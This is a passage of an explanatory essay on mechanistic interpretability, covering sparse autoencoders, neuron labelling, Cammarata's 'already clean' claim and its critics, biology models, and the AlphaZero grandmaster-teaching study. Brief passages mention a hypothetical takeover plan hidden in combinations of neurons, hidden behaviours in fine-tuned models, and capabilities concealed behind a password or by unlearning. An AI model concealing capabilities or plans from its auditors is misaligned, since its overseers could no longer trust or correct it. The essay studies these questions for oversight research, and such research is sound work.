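| 5 × C | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4.95 × C | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

A and B together can reproduce the activations exactly, and so can C alone, but C has a smaller penalty. If this combination of activations occurs often in real text, training will tend to create a feature like C without anyone having to suggest it. The last row shows that the penalty also makes the reconstruction slightly wrong, because understating C's strength a little reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. Many newer autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the strongest few features.

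Nobody has to say in advance what the features will mean, but people still choose the text, the layer, the dictionary size and λ, and these choices affect the results. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how enthusiasm faded in 2024 and 2025, when different teams that mapped the same model got different results. Features that had seemed clearly defined also turned out to be vague. For example, one that supposedly meant "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to religion.

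### How features get their labels

A dictionary of millions of features is useless until somebody works out what they respond to, and there are far too many for people to read. Researchers usually give the job to another language model. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) did this for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and others have since used similar methods on the features of sparse autoencoders:

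1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. Given only the explanation, GPT-4 guesses the neuron's activations on some text.
3. A program compares the guesses with the real activations and gives the explanation a score, with 1 for a perfect match.

Of the 307,200 neurons, just over 1,000 got an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. The researchers also found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 had not explained well.

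This procedure favours concepts that already have words. If a neuron responds to a real regularity in text for which English has no name, GPT-4 has to use the nearest phrase. Its guesses based on that phrase are poor, so the neuron gets a low score. A neuron that responds to a meaningless jumble also gets a low score, so the two can't be distinguished by score alone. OpenAI acknowledged that a neuron might represent a single concept that people don't understand or have words for. But anyone who sorts the results by score and reads from the top will mostly see concepts people have already named.

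A label also depends on which model wrote it. Neuronpedia shows two explanations for one neuron in GPT-2 small. GPT-4 Turbo wrote that the neuron responds to words for personal names or locations, while GPT-5 wrote that it responds to mentions of one particular basketball player and to runs of repeated numerals. At least one of these descriptions is poor, and perhaps both are.

Even a high score may be weak evidence of what the model has learned. Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights, and the resulting features scored similarly to those from trained models. A random network preserves some of the patterns in its input, so a feature's label can accurately describe the text without describing anything the network computes.

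### What the dictionaries leave out

The newsletter Hyperdimensional quotes Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic and leads its interpretability research, as saying that much of what is inside neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

Dictionaries can miss features for rare concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every borough of London, but Anthropic's largest dictionary for it, with over 30 million features, had features for only about 60% of them. The model must represent the others somehow, but they came up too rarely in the text used to train the dictionary for it to learn their features.

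The other is reconstruction error. When OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, the model's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. Such a model is still quite good, but it lacks much of what people found impressive about GPT-4.

Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark found in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that a simple linear formula could predict about half of this error, and over 90% of its size, from the original activations, so it was not pure noise. Larger dictionaries also mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones. The part of the error that the formula could not predict seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features, so a bigger dictionary of the same kind would probably not remove it. That part may come from structure that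 a sum of a few directions cannot describe, such as the curve on which Claude counts characters.

The newer substitute used to build Claude's attribution graphs still had an average error of 21.7%, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the older ones because this substitute does a different job.

The features people find have also been less useful than they hoped. Chris Potts of Stanford University notes in *Methodological disaster zone* that sparse autoencoders do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in a model and using them to steer its output. By 2026, researchers had good reason to ask whether they needed sparse autoencoders.

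### The neuron that detects a V

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata argues that neurons mostly do not mix unrelated concepts. He had helped to spread the opposite view through *Zoom In*, which he wrote with Olah and others in 2020. It described one neuron in the image model InceptionV1 as a mixture of cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks that neuron detects pointy things.

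Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's account of looking again at a grid of images he had already seen hundreds of times. After wondering for a few seconds what single thing they might have in common, he saw that it was a V shape. The neuron also responds to the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that the V is the feature they share.

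Everyone knows what a V is, but some of the best researchers in the field had looked at this neuron for years and could not explain it, because they were looking for nouns. Cammarata has since found more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose or orientation shared by cars, dogs and other objects. As far as he knows, nobody had noticed them before.

This way of working is risky because a clever enough person can find something in common between almost any set of things. Hyperdimensional invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which Italy makes or grows. A description made up after seeing the examples has to predict new cases before anyone should believe it. "V shape" does reasonably well here, since it accounts for the bullet train and the effect of round shapes, neither of which follows from "cats and cars".

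### Superposition or branching

Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to have several meanings got them by a process he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts to detect things related to what it already detects as training goes on. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step followed from the one before, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its meanings unrelated.

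The two explanations make different predictions about smaller networks. If superposition is right, a smaller network should represent more unrelated concepts with each neuron. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones did not do this. Instead, they had broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular cars.

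The improvements also changed the last layer of the network, where he and his colleagues had originally found almost no interpretable neurons. With a better architecture and the same training data and model size, he could easily interpret 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons. He concludes that the original neurons were hard to interpret because the earlier design trained its deep layers badly. This is the most persuasive evidence in the essay, although he judged the neurons himself and calls the essay informal.

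### From 1.7% to 90%

His figures for language models are less certain. Besides the estimate of about 70% for a sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, he gives preliminary results for Qwen3-32B, a publicly available model from Alibaba. In recent models a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or negative, and the two ends of its range, which he calls poles, can mean different things. He estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

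Mowshowitz points out that these numbers are not directly comparable with the 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpreted in 2023. The 1.7% came from the OpenAI project's automatic scores, and Cammarata describes it as the result of the project's most generous measure. Counting only explanations that scored at least 0.8 gives about 0.3% for the same neurons in the same year. Qwen3-32B is also a much newer model. Even for GPT-2 XL, the standard for success changed along with the tools.

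The new percentages also depend on judgement, as Cammarata says. One choice is how far to go into a neuron's weak activations. A neuron that responds strongly to Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Another choice is how broad "one thing" can be. He doesn't think much depends on any exact score, and gives one partly because early readers felt lost without it.

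Some of his examples show that a neuron can be less arbitrary than it looks. One in a frontier language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to web addresses written in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

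He has also found neurons for concepts that have no English name. One tracks the sense of righteousness when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative. Like Wolfram's patterns of clouds, this concept is easy to understand once someone describes it. He reports that neurons for feelings and social cues like this are some of the most common.

### Objections and further tests

The essay was received enthusiastically, particularly at OpenAI, where one employee said people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history. OpenAI was not impartial, though. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the company had recently held talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire, Cammarata's employer.

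Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look to him like mixtures of meanings. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Potts considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the top models work.

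Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be reasonable, because they measure different things. A person can know every word in a dictionary and still not understand a book. Nanda has a related worry about combinations of neurons. In his example, as reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL's neurons form about 47 billion pairs, not counting larger groups, and an audit of single neurons covers none of these combinations.

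Goodfire published a more technical study on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and tested whether short descriptions of its neurons could predict what the neurons do. The results are of uneven value:

- From a neuron's description, another model could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy test, since random text will seldom mention, say, Colorado.
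- When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations guessed from its description, they recovered 73% of the damage that it was possible to repair. The figure applies only where the neuron fires strongly.
- AI agents used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is harder, because a description that was right only by accident would be unlikely to lead to an extreme case.

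Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. They claim only that a neuron's strong activations serve a few purposes that can be described briefly, and that its weak activations matter less. To test the claim about weak activations, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on every token, and the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%.

Even a small increase in prediction error matters, because error falls very slowly as developers use more compute for training. In OpenAI's 2020 scaling experiments, it was roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. If the same rule held here, a 2.9% increase in error would be equivalent to giving up a bit under half of the compute. That is much smaller than the loss with the GPT-4 dictionary.

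*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply posted on LessWrong, repeated the test on other models. It measured how many neurons each of 23 publicly available models must keep on each token for its error to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A person trying to follow how a model processes one token therefore has more neurons to examine in a larger model, even if each neuron is easier to understand.

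Goodfire's figure of 7.8% of activations kept also depended on what Goodfire counted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. It also has a shared expert that processes every token, which Goodfire left untouched. inneratom-ai included the shared expert and found that the model needed 12% of its active neurons. The promised test of the 90% claim itself has not yet appeared.

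### What a neuron does, as opposed to what sets it off

Most labels describe what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, working at Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", but the automatic description of when it fires does not mention the name.

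By this standard, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. The researchers also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This is a small step towards answering Nanda, because at least in this case the neurons had the same subject individually as they did in combination, but a fact is much simpler than a plan.

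Neurons may do as well as learned features for some purposes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computations as sparse autoencoders do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen by their meaning generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in fine-tuned models, and they provided evidence that most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge hide it rather than remove it, much as Greenblatt and colleagues hid abilities behind a password.

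Superposition may still occur in the residual stream, a shared list of numbers that every layer of a language model reads from and adds to. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) suggests that models pack extra features into this list, where space is scarce, and not into the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, researchers could read the neurons directly but would still need something like a dictionary to read the residual stream.

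### Checking features against biology

Researchers can check a proposed meaning for an unnamed feature in a language model only by testing whether it predicts which other text activates the feature. In a model of proteins or DNA, the proposed meaning is a claim about molecules, so researchers can check it against databases and experiments that were not used to train the model.

Elana Simon and James Zou of Stanford did this in *InterPLM* (2024) with ESM-2, a model trained to fill in missing amino acids, the units that make up proteins. Using sparse autoencoders, they found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched known biological concepts such as binding sites. At most 46 individual neurons per layer gave a clear match. This counts against assuming that Cammarata's conclusion holds in biology, though the comparison predates his methods and covers only concepts that biologists had already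 named.

Some features fired where the database Swiss-Prot had no matching entry. One responds to the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. It fired strongly on a protein whose entry did not list the pattern, and other database records supported the feature. Biologists already knew about the Nudix box, so these records independently confirmed only that the Swiss-Prot entry was incomplete. Many other features match no known concept. A language model can write descriptions of them even when nobody knows whether they correspond to anything in nature.

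The Arc Institute's Evo 2 (2025), trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from across the living world, is a similar case. With Goodfire's help, its developers found features for the boundaries of genes' coding regions and for structures in the proteins those genes produce, although nobody had labelled these in the training data. One feature responds to viral DNA that has become part of a bacterium's genome. It also responds to the stretches of viral DNA that bacteria keep as a record of past infections. These features match what biologists already knew, so they are rediscoveries.

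The Alzheimer's work comes closest to a new finding. The company Prima Mente trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA and its chemical markings, and the model could help to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. In January 2026, Goodfire and Prima Mente reported that the model relied heavily on the length of the fragments. Cancer researchers already used fragment length, but nobody had reported it as a sign of Alzheimer's. Goodfire and Prima Mente then built a simple classifier from fragment lengths, and it worked better on a separate group of patients than classifiers built on other known signs.

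The test on new patients supports the link, but the two companies ran it themselves, and it does not explain why the disease should change the lengths. Hospitals also handle blood samples in different ways, which can affect DNA fragments, so the history of the X-ray cues is a reason to want tests at many more hospitals. Fragment length is easy to understand, and people could have measured it. The model drew attention to a connection with this disease that they had not thought to look for.

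### Whether models arrive at the same concepts

Wolfram was unsure whether a network's unnamed clusters are useful ideas or accidents. One way to settle this is to train other networks and see whether they form the same clusters. Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks increasingly will, because they all learn from data produced by the same world. A model trained on photographs and one trained on text should come to represent the same things as similar.

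To measure this, they gave a vision model a set of pictures and a language model the captions. For each item *i*, let *V*ᵢ be the *k* other items that the vision model represents most similarly, and *T*ᵢ the corresponding *k* items for the language model. Then

alignment = average of |*V*ᵢ ∩ *T*ᵢ| / *k*

If each model lists ten neighbours for every item and two are on both lists, the alignment is 0.2. Better language models tended to align better with vision models, which supports the hypothesis. But the highest alignment was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. With ten neighbours and about a thousand items, unrelated models would score about 0.01, so there is clearly some agreement. Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or real disagreement. They also accept that some concepts, such as a belief in freedom of speech, can't be carried over from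 one medium to another, in this case from words to pictures.

In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues at Cornell tested a stronger version of the idea for text. They trained a program to translate one model's representations of text into another's without showing it any text that both models had processed. A program can do this only if the two sets of representations have a similar overall shape. In the best cases, the translations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the second model's actual representations, where 1 is a perfect match. But all the models had learned from human writing, so their agreement is weak evidence about systems that learn from something else.

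Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić (2026) then found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores merely because they are larger. To correct for this, the researchers compared each score with the scores they got after shuffling the items, which removed any true correspondence. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of concepts vanished, but the agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. A vision model and a language model may therefore both place wolves next to dogs but arrange concepts quite differently overall.

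## Teaching AlphaZero's chess ideas to grandmasters

Models that learn from human writing have an obvious reason to end up with human concepts. Google DeepMind gave its chess program, AlphaZero, the rules but no human games, and it became stronger than any person by playing against itself. That makes it a good place to look for concepts people lack. Such concepts are also easier to test in chess than in most subjects, because researchers can show an idea to some of the world's best players, give them new positions and count how many they solve.

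*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in teaching AlphaZero's chess ideas to grandmasters. The researchers first reported it in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.

### Concepts that only the machine has

Schut and colleagues use H for people's concepts and knowledge, along with the abilities these make possible, and M for the machine's equivalent. The overlap, M∩H, is what both have, H−M is what only people have, and M−H is what only the machine has. Most interpretability researchers study the overlap, because they usually search for concepts they can already name. Schut and colleagues wanted to find something in M−H and bring it into H by teaching it to people.

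M−H contains the machine's concepts that people do not currently have, including ones they could understand. A concept leaves M−H as soon as somebody learns it. A machine can be superhuman because it calculates more, because it reasons in new ways with familiar knowledge, or because it has knowledge that people lack. Schut and colleagues exclude only the first of these, so M−H also includes new combinations of old ideas.

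A precedent comes from the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top players, in four games out of five, as U of T Magazine's *AI Learns Everything It Knows from Humans* recounts. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 surprised Lee and the commentators, and players still discuss it. In an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, Hall and Vold argue that AlphaGo's new strategies are a reason to treat AI as a teacher as well as a tool. But one surprising move is weak evidence of a new concept, because a program can also find one by searching further ahead than a person can.

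Even a self-taught system may share many human concepts. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) used probes to predict known chess concepts from the program's activations, and many of the predictions were accurate. These concepts became detectable at around the same stage of training as AlphaZero's knowledge of openings developed quickly. Although AlphaZero had learned without human games, its concepts overlapped substantially with human ones, and anyone looking for M−H had to separate it from that overlap.

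### From a line of play to a vector

AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who will win. A search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses these numbers to decide which continuations to explore. When the search ends, the program has a chosen line of play and a record of other lines it explored and rated lower.

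Schut and colleagues looked for the ideas behind such plans. In one of their examples, White's queen and rooks are close to a weakened Black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to c1 to regroup White's pieces on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to recover, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

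They assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, like a feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. To find one, they compare the chosen line with a rejected one. Let *z*ₜ⁺ be the activations in one layer after *t* moves of the chosen line, and *z*ₜ⁻ the activations after *t* moves of the rejected line. They then look for the vector *v* that solves

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every *t* up to *T*

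Here *T* is the length of the line, and *v* · *z* means multiplying each activation by the matching number in *v* and adding the results. The constraint requires the concept to be at least as strong in the chosen line as in the alternative at every step. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the numbers in *v*, ignoring minus signs. Minimising it pushes most of them to zero, so that the vector contains as little irrelevant information as possible.

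Suppose a layer has three activations. The chosen line's activations minus the rejected line's are (2, 0, 1) after one move and (2, 1, −1) after two. Suppose also that the concept must be stronger in the chosen line by at least 1 each time, which rules out a vector of all zeros. The vectors (0, 2, 1) and (0.5, 0, 0) both meet this requirement, but the procedure chooses the second because its numbers add up to 0.5 rather than 3. In this toy example, the concept is whatever the first activation represents.

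A good plan may also work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, in which case the researchers reverse the inequality. They leave out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates about equally, since there may be no real reason to prefer one. They also add rejected lines that branch off later in the plan, which gives the vector more comparisons to satisfy and makes an accidental solution less likely.

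This procedure needs no human labels, only AlphaZero's record of which line it rated higher. The LessWrong post *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero* connects it with other searches that use contrasting pairs of examples, and cites the researcher Collin Burns's argument that unsupervised methods should keep working on superhuman systems.

Finding a vector proves very little, because the layer that produced many of the concepts has 16,384 activations, far more than the number of comparisons in a line of play. With that many numbers to adjust, some vector will separate almost any two lines. Schut and colleagues accept that many of their vectors represent familiar concepts or apply to only one position, so the experiment depends heavily on how they chose which to keep.

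### Which concepts they kept

The researchers began with positions likely to involve advanced ideas. To find them, they took two versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training, separated by 75 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. By the usual formula, a 75-point gap means the stronger side scores about 61% against the weaker. They kept only positions where the two versions disagreed about the best move.

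They next tested whether each concept could help another network:

1. They collected positions, called prototypes, in which the same vector separated AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one.
2. As a student, they took the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's first choice of move on less than 20% of the prototypes.
3. They trained the student to give moves the same probabilities as the final version on some of the prototypes.
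4. They measured how often it agreed with the final version on prototypes it had not seen.

Any lesson from a stronger player might help a weaker one, so the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Those students improved much less than the ones trained on prototypes. In the paper's examples, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes improved a student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary self-play would have.

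This control also helps with a problem known from subliminal learning, where a student that copies its teacher's outputs can pick up unrelated traits if the two share starting weights. The student here is an earlier version of AlphaZero, so it may become more like the final version whatever positions it trains on, but that should happen with random positions too. It is still hard to interpret why students taught with prototypes of one concept also improved more on random positions. The prototypes may have taught them something about good chess in general as well as the concept.

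The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors. Schut and colleagues attribute this figure to their rule for choosing a student, and the rejected vectors could include ideas the student already had and vectors that represented no general idea. The figure is therefore not a measure of how many of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable.

### New to human games

In the last filtering step, the researchers checked whether each concept was new to people. Nobody can list everything chess players know, so they used games as a substitute, running positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the AlphaZero network and comparing the activations.

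One comparison used the rank, which is the number of independent directions in a set of activations. Suppose that in every human position one activation is exactly double another. Together those two activations cover only one direction. If an AlphaZero game breaks the pattern, it adds a second. With 17,184 positions of each kind, the ranks were:

| Part of the network | Human games | AlphaZero's games |
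|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 |

In layer 19, AlphaZero's games cover 412 more directions than human games, about 5% more. This difference in rank, the number of independent directions, probably doesn't come from a greater variety of board positions, since the rank of AlphaZero's inputs is slightly lower. Schut and colleagues searched layers 19 and 23 because they treat rank as an informal stand-in for the number of concepts, but a direction may not correspond to a concept, let alone a useful one.

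They then scored each concept separately. Let *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on be the main directions in the activations from human games, and *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on those from AlphaZero's games. Using the first *k* of each,

novelty = min ‖*v* − Σ βᵢ*h*ᵢ‖² − min ‖*v* − Σ γᵢ*a*ᵢ‖²

The first term is the error left after rebuilding the concept as well as possible from human directions, and the second is the error left after doing the same with AlphaZero's directions. If the errors are 0.5 and 0.2, the novelty score is 0.3. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability stage. Of 10,000 candidates, about 240 would pass the teachability stage and 175 would pass both.

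This measures H only indirectly. A grandmaster may understand an idea but never play it because she thinks it is too risky, and the idea would then look new. Conversely, AlphaZero's network may detect a pattern in a human game that neither player noticed. Some of AlphaZero's ideas may also have entered human chess through people studying its games, as Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan did in *Game Changer* (2019).

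### Four grandmasters

The four grandmasters in the study were among the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players, and all held or had held world championship titles. Schut and colleagues suspected that only people at the limits of human chess knowledge could learn AlphaZero's concepts, so they chose players this strong.

Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each test. The study had three phases:

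1. For about two hours, the player tried to find the best continuation in 12 or 16 positions.
2. For about an hour, the player studied the same positions alongside AlphaZero's chosen lines.
3. For about two hours, the player tried new positions based on the same concepts.

The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or second test. They did not tell the players which concept a puzzle belonged to, and gave no explanation in words. According to Schut and colleagues' preprint, a player who chose the right move for the wrong reasons got no credit.

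| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16 puzzles. The published paper reports 15, but the difference hardly matters.

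All four players improved, and the share of puzzles they solved together rose by 22 percentage points after teaching. If each puzzle were an independent trial, the 95% interval for that rise would run from about 4 to 40 points. The real uncertainty is larger, because the results come from only four people and 13 concepts and so are not independent. The first player also accounts for 5 of the 11 extra solutions. The other three players went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, and the same interval for them runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 38. If teaching had no effect and each player were equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve one time in 16.

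Schut and colleagues also analyse the results by concept. Players did better on eight concepts, the same on three and worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error of 0.12 would make this strong evidence of improvement, but it is hard to reconcile with their counts. The standard error would be about 0.32 even if the gains were as uniform as those counts allow, with five concepts up by two puzzles, three up by one and two down by one. The average gain would be more than twice that, so there is still evidence of some improvement, but it is much weaker than the published figure suggests. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

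### A queen sacrifice, and space before material

One player went from solving none of four puzzles on a concept to solving two of four. In one of the early puzzles, the player developed a bishop to e3, a natural move that brings out a piece and helps to control the centre. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5 first. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive it away and the bishop retreats to e3, so White seems only to have given Black a free pawn move.

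But that pawn move weakens the squares around Black's king. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. Players who sacrifice a queen usually get something immediate in return, such as checkmate. Here White goes on developing pieces, and the sacrifice works because of the weakness at h6, whereas White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

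Another puzzle for the same concept involves the queen move Qd2. In one continuation, White later advances the b-pawn directly in front of White's king and lets Black take it. Players normally leave such pawns unmoved to shelter the king, but here the advance opens lines that Black is badly placed to use. The player called the queen move useful and the plan to push the pawn "not natural".

Schut and colleagues describe the common idea as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, often to improve the placement of one's own pieces. They admit that this description may be incomplete and that it is not immediately clear why the two positions belong to one concept. To learn more, they measured how AlphaZero's concept relates to concepts people have labelled, and found links to White gaining space and to recapturing pieces. These links fit the puzzles but do not define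 the concept.

The improvement from none to two is also too small to show on its own that the teaching worked. If the player could have solved two of the eight puzzles without teaching, a random split would put both in the second test about one time in five.

The preprint also discusses a concept that the grandmaster did not learn, in which AlphaZero prioritises space over material. Material is the total value of a side's pieces, and space is the area that a side controls, usually behind its advanced pawns. The side with more space can move its pieces around the board easily, while the opponent's pieces get in each other's way. A player who gives up material for space takes an easily counted loss for an advantage that may take many moves to matter.

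Chess teachers explain both ideas to beginners, so this grandmaster certainly knew them. The difficulty was presumably in judging when the exchange is worth making, which depends on the details of the position. An hour with a few examples of each concept is very little training in that kind of judgement, so the failure is little evidence of whether longer training would work.

### What the players learned

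The puzzles measure agreement with AlphaZero. The program is much stronger than any grandmaster, so its move is usually a good guide, but a player who found a different and equally good plan would get no credit. A player may also have good reason to disagree. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero's training rewards the best possible play, whereas people also play against an opponent with limited time and energy. A plan that needs a long run of exact moves may be excellent for AlphaZero but a poor choice for a tired person, even one who understands it.

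The larger problem is that the study had no comparison group. During the second phase, each player saw a dozen or more cases in which AlphaZero rejected an obvious move for a strange one. A player could learn from this to distrust obvious moves and spend longer on strange ones, without learning any of the three or four concepts. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that players at this level already look for non-obvious ideas routinely. That makes this explanation less likely, but the first player solved none of the first 12 puzzles, so the habit was evidently not enough to solve them.

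The network experiment had a suitable control, because some of the student networks trained on random positions. A similar control for people would show some grandmasters equally strange AlphaZero moves from unrelated concepts, then give everyone the same test. A third group could take both tests without seeing any solutions, to measure the effect of practice. But each group would need several world champions, and there are few of them.

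If the taught players did better than both groups, that would be good evidence that they understood the concept well enough to use it, even if they could not put it into words. People can often apply a pattern they cannot describe, as Hegdé's untrained observers did when they learned to detect signs of cancer in mammograms from feedback alone. The grandmasters called the puzzles "very complicated", but they also discussed the purpose of particular plans, which suggests that they understood at least some of the reasons for AlphaZero's moves. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), which summarises an extract from Grace Huckins's book, reports that the magazine considers it hard to judge how complete the players' understanding was.

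### Concepts the study could not have found

Even a perfect result for the 13 concepts would not show that people can understand everything in M−H, because the method looked only for concepts represented by a single direction. It could have missed concepts that AlphaZero represents along a curve, as Claude represents the number of characters in a line of text, or plans that combine several concepts.

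The teachability filter creates a more serious bias. The researchers kept a concept only if a weaker network could learn it from examples, because they wanted the grandmasters to have a reasonable chance. This was sensible for a first attempt, but if AlphaZero has concepts that cannot be taught, the filter would have removed them before a person saw them. Results from the remaining concepts could therefore overstate how much of AlphaZero's chess people can understand.

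A concept that the student network learned could still be beyond any grandmaster, because the student had the same design as its teacher and could change its weights after every pass through the examples. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues raise the possibility that some concepts are intrinsically hard for people. The grandmasters' failures can't establish this, because four puzzles per concept are too few to distinguish a small improvement from none, and a player who fails after an hour might succeed after a month. Schut and colleagues suggest giving players unlimited time and letting them play their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it replies. If networks reliably learned a concept that strong players still couldn't use after such teaching, it would be a serious candidate for one that people can't understand.

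In later work, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another chess program that plays at grandmaster level. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% in its deeper ones, which they describe as drifting towards "alien representations". The lower accuracy shows only that these human concepts are harder to find in the deeper layers. Those layers may hold concepts that people lack, or they may have dropped information that the network no longer needs once it is close to choosing a move. Lomasov and colleagues did not try to teach people any concepts beyond the human ones they tested for.

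### Beyond chess

Been Kim, one of the DeepMind researchers behind the AlphaZero study, has shifted her interpretability work towards teaching people at least some of what networks have learned, and she used the grandmaster study to test this approach. Newsroom America reports that she draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of the zone of proximal development, the range of things a learner cannot yet do alone but can do with help. A person may therefore be unable to learn a concept that could be taught to someone who already knows more, which is another reason not to treat a single failed lesson as a limit on what humans can learn.

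It is far from clear that the method will work outside chess. A chess puzzle fits on one board, its answer is a single move, and AlphaZero can supply a solution that everyone has good reason to trust. According to the magazine's extract, science has no obvious equivalent. A prediction about a new material might take months of laboratory work to check, so a student could not practise on a dozen examples in an afternoon.

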